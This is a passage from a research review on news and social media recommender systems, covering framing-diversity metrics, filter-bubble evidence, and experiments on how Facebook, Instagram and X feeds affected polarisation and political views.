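Framing and news category were related in both datasets, so a system that looks for an unfamiliar frame will sometimes move the reader from politics to crime instead of showing a different framing of the same political story. Dattawad and colleagues suggest holding the category constant while varying the frame. They leave fragmentation to future work, so their results show how varied each user's recommendations were but not whether different users saw the same framings.

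Other researchers have compared framings between users. Polimeno and colleagues describe a social media study by Hada and colleagues, who used software to find posts about immigration that explicitly named a problem, then measured how much users' exposure to such viewpoints overlapped. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) applies RADio's metrics earlier, when a system gathers candidate articles. It compares the candidates' frames with those in the whole collection and in the user's history, and omits the rank weights because the candidates aren't yet in their final order.

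### Why exposure isn't understanding

All these scores measure what a system offered. The user may not have looked at the list, opened the article, read to the end or accepted the article's explanation.

The gap between what an app recommends and what people read can be large. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of logs from a news app with 1,583 user profiles. On days when a user had a recommendation list, only 11.3% of clicks were on articles in that list. Lists of the same length drawn at random from all the articles recommended that day would have included the articles behind 9.1% of clicks. Users reached most articles through headline sections and other parts of the app, so a fragmentation score based on the recommendation lists would have described a small part of their reading.

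Clicks are closer to reading, but comparing them with recommendations can mislead. The largest news category made up 37% of recommendations and 69% of clicks. Part of such a difference can come from counting alone, because a person who clicks twice can't cover more than two categories. Park corrected for this by randomly sampling each user's recommendations to match their number of clicks. Before the correction, the average gap in how evenly recommendations and clicks covered the categories was 0.288 on a scale from 0 to 1. After it, the gap was 0.032 among users with at least five clicks, although clicks were still more concentrated by other measures.

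Researchers could sort the three readers' survey explanations of the flood by Entman's four functions and calculate the overlap as they do for articles. The readers might all blame the drains because B and C had heard about them from neighbours, or they might disagree after reading the same article, and a fragmentation score would not detect either case.

### How much overlap is desirable?

Even with a perfect measure, an editor would have to decide what score to aim for. Vrijenhoek and colleagues base their targets on the media law scholar Natali Helberger's four models of democracy, in which news has different roles.

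| Model | What news is for | Overlap in stories | Balance of viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Helping people pursue their own interests and decide for themselves | Can be low | No target |
| Participatory | Preparing people to take an active part in society | High | In proportion to their place in society |
| Deliberative | Helping people debate and look for agreement | High | Equal |
| Critical | Challenging injustice and amplifying marginalised voices | Unclear | Tilted towards neglected views |

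In the liberal model, fragmentation is acceptable because people know what they need. Readers may choose mainly celebrity news, though the recommender should still report major issues at important moments such as elections. The participatory and deliberative models require a common agenda, since people can't act together on an issue or debate it if many of them have never heard of it. For the critical model, Vrijenhoek and colleagues argue for low fragmentation so that everyone notices imbalances of power, but they leave its entry blank in their table of targets.

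High overlap is compatible with substantial personalisation. A participatory recommender could give a beginner a short explanation of the budget and an economist a detailed one. Their fragmentation score would be 0, even though they received no articles in common.

Some researchers now test recommenders against explicit targets. *D-RDW* (2025), for example, reports its results for fragmentation and other metrics alongside target values. This makes the editorial choice visible, whereas a system tuned only to clicks leaves it unstated. A manifesto from a workshop on news recommenders, by Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020), warns against treating any one measure of diversity as a gold standard. A publisher that simply maximises diversity can fragment the news supply.

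A target for balanced framing could apply to each reader or only to the audience as a whole. In the flood example, each of the three explanations reaches one reader, so the balance across the audience is equal. Vrijenhoek and colleagues write that such a balance across all recommendations is enough, but their formula scores each user separately and averages the results, so this case would get a lower score. The deliberative model gives a reason to prefer the formula, because A, B and C can hardly weigh the three explanations against each other if each has read only one.

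## Does personalisation narrow the stories and viewpoints a population encounters?

The filter-bubble hypothesis holds that personalisation confines each person to their own selection of information. Eli Pariser coined the term and argued in 2011 that filter bubbles divide people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already warned that recommenders could cater to people's existing tastes and leave them unable to relate to others' views. *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014) sets out these arguments and the opposing one that recommenders could make people more alike by sharing information between those who would never otherwise communicate.

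The debate mixes up three claims that need separate tests. Narrowing means each person sees less variety. Separation means different people have less in common. Convergence means the whole population's attention gathers on the same few items. The invented example below shows how two readers' news might change.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Stories each | Share in common | Top story's share of all reading |
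|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Election, flood | Election, cup final | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Both get only the biggest story | Election | Election | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Each gets only a personal favourite | Flood | Cup final | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Each discovers the other's story | Election, flood, cup final | Election, flood, cup final | 3 | 100% | 33% |

In a simple example, two readers both read a story about the election, and each also reads a different favourite. If personalisation then shows both only the election story, each sees less variety but they have more in common. If it shows each only their favourite, they see less variety and have nothing in common. If it instead adds each reader's favourite to the other's reading, they read all the same stories, even though the election makes up a smaller share of what they read. People's reading can therefore become more alike without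 concentrating on a few popular stories.

Some definitions of a filter bubble cover only the narrowing of what one user sees. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (Strecker, Bekavac and colleagues, 2025) quotes Michiels and colleagues, who define a technological filter bubble as a fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations. By that definition, two readers whose recommendations have narrowed to only the election are both in filter bubbles, even if the bubbles are identical.

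### Recommendations that gave listeners more in common

Hosanagar and colleagues studied an add-on for iTunes, Apple's music software. While a song played, the add-on suggested songs by six similar artists. It measured similarity mostly from the music itself and only slightly from other listeners' behaviour. Users could also browse the play histories of people with similar libraries.

The researchers compared 858 people who installed the add-on in March 2007 with 858 who installed it in May or later. The later group could serve as a control because their music libraries recorded what they had added before installing it. The researchers measured how the artists people added in March and April compared with those they had added in January and February.

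Among people with the add-on, the share of pairs who had added at least one artist in common rose from 24% to 46%. In the control group, it stayed at about 20%. But people with the add-on also added 78% more songs than before, while the control group added 8% fewer, and people who collect more music are more likely to overlap by chance. If two people each pick five artists at random from a list of 100, they have a 23% chance of sharing at least one. If each picks ten, the chance is 67%, although their tastes have not changed.

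Hosanagar and colleagues separated the effect of consuming more songs from the effect of choosing more similar artists by randomly sampling each group's later songs to match the number in the earlier period. They averaged the results over 1,000 samples. With volume held equal, the share of pairs with an artist in common still rose from 24% to 35% in the add-on group, but only from 19% to 20% in the control group. This reduced the add-on's estimated effect from 23 percentage points to 10, so a little under half of the original effect came from people choosing a more similar mix of artists, and the rest came from volume.

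The number of artists from whom the add-on group had added at least one song rose from about 31,000 to 56,000, and the group's additions became more evenly spread across artists, so its members weren't simply converging on hits. The researchers also sorted listeners into five clusters by taste to check whether the clusters were drifting apart as their members became more alike. They found that listeners in different clusters became more alike too, even with volume held equal.

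However, users chose whether to install the add-on rather than being randomly assigned to use it. The researchers matched the groups on past behaviour such as library size and monthly downloads, but people who install a tool for discovering music may have been about to explore new music anyway. The researchers also excluded people who removed the add-on, which may have made the effect look larger.

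A two-week experiment by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer avoided self-selection by assigning recommendations at random. Recommendations left the variety of each person's purchases unchanged or raised it, but they made sales across the site more concentrated. According to the summary in Wharton's *Funded Phd Research*, people explored new products, but similar people explored the same kinds. Niche products sold more than before but lost market share because sales of popular products grew even more.

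### Personalised lists compared with common ones

Both of those studies compared recommendations with no recommendations. The results look different when the alternative is a list that many people share.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, they all saw a row of ten podcasts to try. One group saw podcasts that a model predicted each person would follow, based on their music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country. Both lists aimed only to increase podcast listening, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of personalisation from that of the engagement target.

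Personalised lists increased podcast streams by 29%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the lists reduced by 11.5% a measure of how evenly each person's listening was spread across categories such as comedy and true crime. Listeners' mixes of categories also became 6% more different from one another. At least as measured by category, personalisation narrowed what each person listened to and made listeners less alike.

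The personalised list also drew in people who would otherwise not have listened at all, which complicates the narrowing figure. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast with either list, and still found less variety. But they couldn't tell how much of the fall in variety came from people choosing podcasts with fewer category labels. The row of recommendations also disappeared once someone had streamed or followed a podcast, so the experiment tested a first introduction to podcasts rather than months of personalised listening.

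### One slot on a German news site

The closest evidence on news comes from a large German news site whose homepage normally showed every visitor the same articles in the same order. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2020), in *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, tested personalisation in the fourth slot from December 2017 to May 2018. On each visit, the site randomly filled that slot with either the editor's choice or an algorithm's. The algorithm predicted which subject the reader was most likely to click on, then moved an article on that subject into the slot from the roughly 80 already on the homepage.

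When the researchers compared each reader's personalised visits with the same reader's other visits, personalisation raised clicks on the slot by about 4%, or roughly one extra click per 1,000 visits. A simple comparison of all visits found 1.1% fewer clicks with personalisation. The results differ partly because the within-reader comparison excludes people who visited only once, and the algorithm knew little about them. The editor outperformed the algorithm for readers with up to about five earlier visits and on days with major breaking news.

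Claussen and colleagues measured variety by squaring each subject's share of a reader's clicks and adding the results, so a higher score means less variety. A reader who splits clicks evenly between politics and sport scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while one who reads only politics scores 1. The average was about 0.75, and personalisation raised the score for the fourth slot by about 5%. For someone who reads only two subjects, this is like the favourite's share of clicks rising from 85% to 88%.

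The score for the rest of the homepage rose by only 0.5%. Since the fourth slot drew about 3% of the site's clicks, the experiment changed little of what people read overall. The slot drew only about one click per 36 visits, so many readers' scores for it must be based on very few clicks, and a single click automatically scores 1.

The next version, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021), puts the increase at 6%. Readers' choices narrowed little on early visits, when the algorithm relied mostly on what other people were reading. The narrowing grew as readers returned and the algorithm collected more data on them, though at a slowing rate. This pattern suggests that the personal data caused the narrowing. People who had read a narrow range of subjects before the experiment read an even narrower range during it.

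Claussen and colleagues also linked the reduction in variety to low digital literacy and extreme political views, but this evidence is much weaker because they measured neither directly. Their proxy for low digital literacy was never visiting on a laptop or desktop computer. In a separate survey of 497 German internet users, people who didn't read news on such computers scored 0.42 points lower on a five-point literacy test. The proxy for extreme views was the share of votes that far-left and far-right parties won in the reader's state, which is a poor guide to any one reader's views.

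The outcome in these tests was the share of clicks on political stories, not the variety score. Personalisation raised this share more among readers without a computer and in states with more votes for extreme parties. An increase need not mean less variety, because someone who normally reads about sport and starts clicking on politics is reading more widely. For voter turnout, a proxy for political knowledge, the 2020 paper's text and table give opposite results. Claussen and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory.

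The fall in variety and the findings on literacy and extreme views appear in the abstracts of both working papers, but not in the abstract of the version published in *Management Science*, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024). That abstract focuses on clicks and reports that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise them by up to 13%.

### Simulated populations that grow alike

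Other researchers have studied whether the feedback loop makes people more alike over time. Fleder and Hosanagar argued in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009) that recommenders can lead each person to new products while leading everyone to the same ones. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt made an influential argument in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) that repeatedly retraining a system on choices it has already influenced makes its users more alike.

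Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user chose one, based on how much they expected to like it and how high it appeared in their list. The researchers then measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the user the system rated as most similar. Some overlap is desirable, since people with the same tastes should like the same things, so they compared it with the overlap under an ideal recommender, which had exact data on how much each user would enjoy every item.

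When the system trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under an ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. When it retrained at every step, the gap kept growing, without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who enjoyed their items less than they would have with the ideal recommender tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'. Randomly paired users also became more alike than under the ideal recommender, most of all when the system recommended popular items.

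The simulated recommenders therefore made people more alike than their tastes warranted, but this doesn't show that every recommender makes people more alike than they would be without one. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues also found that reweighting the training data to account for past recommendations could reduce the excess overlap and increase enjoyment, so retraining doesn't have to have this effect.

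Later simulations use records of real behaviour and give less uniform results. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports that most of the recommenders it tested made each person's purchases more varied but made purchases across all users less varied. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues started from Amazon purchases and music-listening histories from Last.fm. They ran eight recommenders for two simulated years, retraining them monthly, and varied how often users followed the recommendations.

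In the Amazon simulations, full reliance on recommendations more than doubled the average overlap between users for three of the eight recommenders. Under one of those three, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, were 36% higher when users followed recommendations 80% of the time instead of 20%. In the Last.fm simulations, overlap rose by at most about 15%, and one recommender slightly reduced it. The same software can therefore make users' choices much more alike in a shop but hardly more alike in a music library.

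Barlacchi and colleagues also argue that the feedback loop reduces the variety of what each user consumes. At the end of the simulations, users who relied more on recommendations generally had more varied consumption, but variety had fallen over time at every level of reliance. It fell even when users ignored the recommendations completely, so at least part of the fall must have another cause. One possible cause is the rule for choices made without recommendations, which took 40% of a user's options from things that user had consumed before and another 40% from things that were currently popular.

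### Separating personalisation from the reward for engagement

None of these studies varied the engagement target and personalisation independently. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, did so in simulations, using a ranking with two settings:

- η (eta) is the extra weight for liking or sharing an article after clicking on it. A plain click adds 1 point to the article's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η.
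- λ (lambda) is the degree of personalisation. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each have their own ranking, and a click in one group counts towards the other groups' rankings at 1 − λ of its value.

If a left-leaning reader clicks on an article and shares it when η is 100, the article gains 101 points in the left-leaning group's ranking. When λ is 0, it also gains 101 points in the other two groups' rankings, so everyone continues to see the same list. When λ is 1, it gains no points in those two rankings.

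To make the simulated readers realistic, the researchers first observed 432 Americans choosing from lists of ten articles in random order. People were somewhat more likely to click on articles that were near the top or matched their own politics. After clicking, participants who were strongly left-wing or right-wing said they would like or share the article about half the time, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else. A high η therefore gives people with strong views more influence over the ranking. With η at 100, a click adds an average of 51 points if it comes from someone who likes or shares half the time, and 36 if it comes from someone who does so 35% of the time.

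D'Ignazi and colleagues measured extremity as the average distance from the political centre of the articles people clicked on, and polarisation as the gap between the average positions of the articles that right-leaning and left-leaning readers clicked on. In the simulations, increasing either personalisation or the reward for engagement raised both measures. Full personalisation with no reward for engagement produced more polarisation than a full reward with no personalisation. It also produced about as much extremity on gender and vaccination, and more on immigration and climate change. Combining the two produced the most polarisation and extremity on every topic.

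The larger effect of personalisation on polarisation follows partly from the design. Without personalisation, everyone sees the same list, so left-leaning and right-leaning readers can differ only in what they pick from it. Full personalisation also lets each group's past choices change what its members see first.

The researchers then tested the ranking on 1,534 people, whose clicks and likes changed the lists that later participants saw. They compared only two versions, one with both settings at zero and one with both at their maximum, so the experiment can't show which setting caused the effects. In the personalised version with engagement rewards, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on articles from the far end of their own side. Centrist articles fell from an average position of 2.4 in the shared list to 5.5 in the right-leaning group's list, while far-right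 articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2.

Extremity increased significantly on three of the four topics, all except climate change, and polarisation increased on all except gender. People who used the same evolving list influenced each other's choices, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with the same number of independent participants. Each topic and version had only three separate lists, too few for a significance test that treated each list as one observation. The differences remained significant when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50.

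### Why findings on filter bubbles conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare personalisation with:

| Study | What the recommendations replaced | What researchers counted | Variety for each person | What people had in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosanagar and colleagues | No recommendations | Artists | Rose | Rose |
| Lee and Hosanagar | No recommendations | Products | Unchanged or rose | Sales became more concentrated |
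| Holtz and colleagues | Podcasts popular with a demographic group | Podcast categories | Fell | Fell |
| Claussen and colleagues | An editor's choice for everyone | News subjects | Fell | No comparison between readers |
| D'Ignazi and colleagues | One shared ranking based on clicks | Political slant of outlets | No measure for each person | Left and right grew further apart on most topics |

Recommendations can give people more in common when they would otherwise search on their own and find different things. Replacing a list that everyone sees with personal lists is likely to have the opposite effect. On a single news platform, personalisation might therefore leave readers with more articles in common than if they searched for themselves, but fewer than if they all saw the editor's front page. For a newspaper deciding whether to personalise its homepage, the relevant comparison is with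 the front page.

The baseline also matters on social media. In Milli and colleagues' study, engagement ranking showed people more political tweets from the other side than a chronological feed did. The chronological feed was already politically one-sided, so even a selection of provocative tweets could add some variety.

The effect also depends on the type of recommender. Collaborative filtering bases recommendations on other users' behaviour, which favours items that many people have already chosen. Content-based systems match items by their features, so they can recommend an artist few people have heard. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a comparison using film data in which collaborative filtering made consumption more concentrated and a content-based recommender made it less concentrated. The iTunes add-on relied mostly on content, which may help explain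 why its users explored so many artists.

The same survey describes conflicting audits of YouTube. Some found a stronger filter bubble for right-leaning users, while others found that YouTube favoured mainstream content. These findings are compatible if YouTube steers most viewers towards mainstream channels but shows right-leaning viewers more videos that match their politics than it shows left-leaning viewers. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) cites experiments on viewers' opinions by Liu and colleagues, which found only limited polarising effects from short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendations on YouTube. That result doesn't show whether YouTube narrows what people see, because people can see a narrower selection without changing their minds.

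Researchers also count different things, which adds to the confusion. Two people who listen to different true-crime podcasts overlap if a study counts categories but not if it counts programmes.

Counts of artists, products and subjects also provide almost no evidence about framing. A reader who clicks only on politics counts as narrow even after reading three rival explanations of the budget. D'Ignazi and colleagues came closest to measuring framing because all ten articles in each list covered the same event. Their participants could have had a fragmentation score of 0 while the slant of their reading diverged. But the researchers classified each article by its outlet's political position, not by the problem, cause or remedy it presented.

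## Does an algorithmic feed change how people interpret political events?

People who read differently slanted reports of an event may come to interpret it differently, or they may discount the slant and keep the view they had. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to feeds and later asking them all about the same events. The largest experiments of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election.

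### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns both platforms, ran the experiments with a team of outside academics and could not veto their findings. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

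The political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues led the main experiment on ranking, which covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, some users got a reverse-chronological feed and the rest kept the platform's algorithm. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. According to Iyer, they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

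Facebook's chronological feed showed people almost 50% less uncivil content than its algorithmic feed, but more than two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Politically like-minded sources supplied 48.1% of the chronological feed, compared with 53.7% of the algorithmic one. Sources from the other side supplied 18.7%, compared with 20.7%, so more of the chronological feed came from the middle.

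These changes had no statistically significant effect on affective polarisation, polarisation over political issues, political knowledge or turnout.

Two companion experiments on Facebook also found no change in polarisation. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports an experiment that cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. The cut had no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including belief in false claims. In the other experiment, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds for three months. Those people knew less about the news afterwards, which Guess attributed to reshared posts coming more often from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

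With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain so many null results. In NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, the project's academic leaders suggest that a few months may have been too short, that the platforms had already been around for many years, or that people had other sources of information. The feeds also contained little politics, with links to political news making up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook during the election period.

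### The dispute over Facebook's temporary changes

Meta altered Facebook's usual algorithm during part of the main experiment. Around the election, it made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed, intended to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

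Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate the effect of the changes. They found that from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower than at other times that year. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

The temporary changes could explain nearly half of that gap. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in a chronological feed, an algorithmic feed of the same length contained about 59. If the changes had cut the algorithm's figure by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 (59 divided by 0.76), which is 22% fewer than the chronological feed instead of 41% fewer.

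This is only a rough estimate. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and the experiment had been running for almost six weeks by 3 November. On the other hand, a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden part of the effect of the changes.

The criticism mainly concerns what people saw. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so they have not shown that the ordinary algorithm would have changed anyone's views. Facebook has also reduced the visibility of news and political content several times since 2020, as *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes, so the 2020 results apply to a feed that no longer exists.

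### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most people in the Meta experiments had used an algorithmic feed for years, so taking it away can't show how it affected them when they first got it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off. The experiment ran on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement.

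The researchers recruited active US users of X through the polling company YouGov. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic "For You" feed, the default, and 24% used the chronological "Following" feed. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

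This produced four groups. Comparing the first two columns below gives the effect of switching the algorithm on, and comparing the last two gives the effect of switching it off.

| | Stayed chronological (626 people) | Switched on (580) | Stayed algorithmic (1,918) | Switched off (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations of Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
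| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The figures on followed accounts cover only the 2,387 people who shared their account names.

The question about Donald Trump comes close to measuring interpretation directly, because everyone was judging the same criminal investigations. The researchers asked whether these were contrary to the rule of law, undermined democracy, or were an attempt to stop Trump's campaign or an attack on people like the participant. Switching the algorithm on raised the share who found the investigations unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points (95% range 0.8 to 10.2). It raised the share without a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). People also gave more priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

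The ranges are wide because only about 1,200 people began on the chronological feed. Testing many questions also increases the risk that some will show an effect by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

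Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index moved by 0.02 SD, and the published figures imply a 95% range of about −0.03 to 0.06. If switching it off had fully reversed the effect of switching it on, the index would have moved by −0.12, far outside that range. The lack of a reversal is therefore not just due to too few participants.

Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarisation, and the combined estimate for each was within 0.005 SD of zero. The algorithm changed people's views of particular events but did not make them like the other party less.

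### What X's algorithm showed people

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up a larger share of the algorithmic feed by 2.9 percentage points, and liberal posts by 1.0 point. This group's chronological feeds contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, so liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in the algorithmic feed, but by a smaller margin.

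Who was posting changed more. Posts by news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic one, while posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Someone who switched to the algorithmic feed would therefore be more likely to hear about the investigations from an activist and less likely to hear from a news organisation. The experiment doesn't show how much this mattered, because the switch also changed the amount of entertainment and the number of posts from strangers.

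Conservative posts made up a larger share of political posts in the algorithmic feed for Democrats (9.3% against 5.4%) as well as for Republicans and independents (54.2% against 52.4%). A system that only matched posts to readers' politics would have shown Democrats fewer conservative posts. This result, like the party gap that Epstein and colleagues found, has more than one possible explanation. Conservative posts may have drawn more engagement across X, or Democrats may have been quicker to reply to posts they disliked. Among activists, however, the algorithm favoured those from the reader's own side.

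The political direction of the effect may therefore be specific to X in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues note that it could depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. The experiment took place after Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), regards the shift as a by-product of ranking for engagement, which could favour other politics elsewhere. The data can't show whether the owner's preferences played a part.

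The change in views came mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

### Why switching off may not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm shows people activists' accounts, which they then follow. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so people keep seeing the activists' posts after leaving the algorithmic feed.

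Several results fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, and conservative activists in particular. By the end of the experiment, a chronological feed would have shown the people who switched 60% more posts by conservative accounts than it showed people who had kept the chronological feed throughout. There had been no such difference before the experiment. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change which kinds of accounts people followed.

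Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) states that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. This goes further than the experiment's design allows, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers inferred persistence by comparing different people.

If long-term users of the algorithm had built up a conservative set of accounts over the years, they should be at least as likely to follow a conservative account as people who had used it for only seven weeks. Among long-term users, 9.8% followed one, compared with 11.7% of the seven-week users. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it adds no support for the explanation.

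A simpler explanation is that people who have changed their minds don't change them back just because the posts stop. In that case, switching the algorithm off would have little effect even if every account the algorithm had introduced were also removed. To separate the two explanations, researchers could switch the algorithm on for a group of people, switch it off again, and hide the newly followed accounts from half of them.

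The asymmetry could also come from differences between the people who started on each feed. Random assignment makes the comparison within each starting group fair, but people had chosen their starting feed themselves. Those who began on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, and the results barely changed. They also found that people with characteristics similar to those of chronological users did not respond differently from others.

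These checks make age, education and news habits unlikely explanations, but they can't rule out traits that nobody measured. For example, a desire for control might lead someone both to reject the default feed and to react more strongly when forced back onto it. Some of the chronological users had probably tried the algorithm before, so switching it on was not always their first exposure. The experiment also doesn't cover people who are new to X.

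Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether provide another test, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook reduced polarisation in 2018. In 2020 it also appeared to reduce support for Trump, though that result missed the researchers' own threshold for significance. Both findings fit the idea that followed accounts matter, but they can't confirm it because leaving a platform removes so much else.

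### Moving hostile posts up or down

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead changed how often people saw one kind of post.

The study's browser extension sent each participant's "For You" posts to a language model, which checked the political ones for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

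The study took place in the summer of 2024 and lasted ten days, with no changes for the first three. It consisted of two experiments, each with its own control group:

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, on a 100-point scale | +2.11 | −2.48 |
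| 95% range | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Change in anger while scrolling, on a 100-point scale | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The shifts in warmth are about as large as the average change in the United States over three years. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But both ranges nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. Removing nearly all the hostile posts also had no more effect than adding about a quarter, which is odd. Feelings may not change in proportion to the number of posts, or the estimates may be too imprecise to show that they do.

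Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* overstates the conclusion. Piccardi and colleagues showed that a change in ranking can alter how people feel about the other party, but they did not compare X's ranking with an unranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues made that comparison and found no effect on affective polarisation. The two results are compatible if X's algorithmic and chronological feeds contain similar amounts of hostility, or if differences in other content offset the difference in hostility.

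Hostile posts also did not draw more engagement than milder political posts. But political posts overall drew more engagement than non-political ones, so a feed tuned to predicted engagement could still show people more hostility by showing them more politics.

The Facebook experiment is harder to reconcile with this one, because its chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half without changing feelings towards the other party. The difference may be due to how much politics participants saw. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and politics or social issues made up 32% of the posts that participants viewed before the changes began. Incivility on Facebook is also not necessarily about politics.

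The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello told Scientific American that the effects might also fade or build up over time. When Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, they found no significant difference in emotions. The six-month Prosocial Ranking Challenge found small reductions in affective polarisation with other rankings, so such effects can last longer than a few weeks while the new feed stays in place.

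### Effects on friends and over many years

All these experiments changed only some people's feeds. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes them a poor guide to how a ranking affects a whole society.

One reason is that people influence each other. A participant with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and passed on. Suppose an algorithmic feed makes people two points colder towards the other party through what they read themselves, and another three points through friends who have become angrier. An experiment that removes the algorithm for one person but not for their friends would detect an effect of two points, although removing it for everybody would produce five. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to assign whole groups of friends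 and relatives to the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no experiment that had done so.

Another reason is that removing a cause doesn't always remove its effect. Someone who has learnt a language with the app Duolingo will still speak it after a week without the app, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. Researchers could make the same mistake about a feed that people have used for a decade, and the asymmetry on X suggests that this concern is more than theoretical.

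These arguments weaken the case that a null result proves algorithms are harmless, but they aren't evidence of harm. Anyone whose theory fails a test can say that the real effect works through friends or takes years to appear. Effects can also be smaller across a whole platform than in an experiment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of X's Community Notes, fact-checks that users write and attach to posts. The notes seemed to have a large effect, but a model of how posts spread predicted that they would hardly change what people saw, because influential accounts spread many false posts before a note appeared. Later observations confirmed that the notes came too late to greatly reduce engagement with misinformation.

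### Effects on what people post

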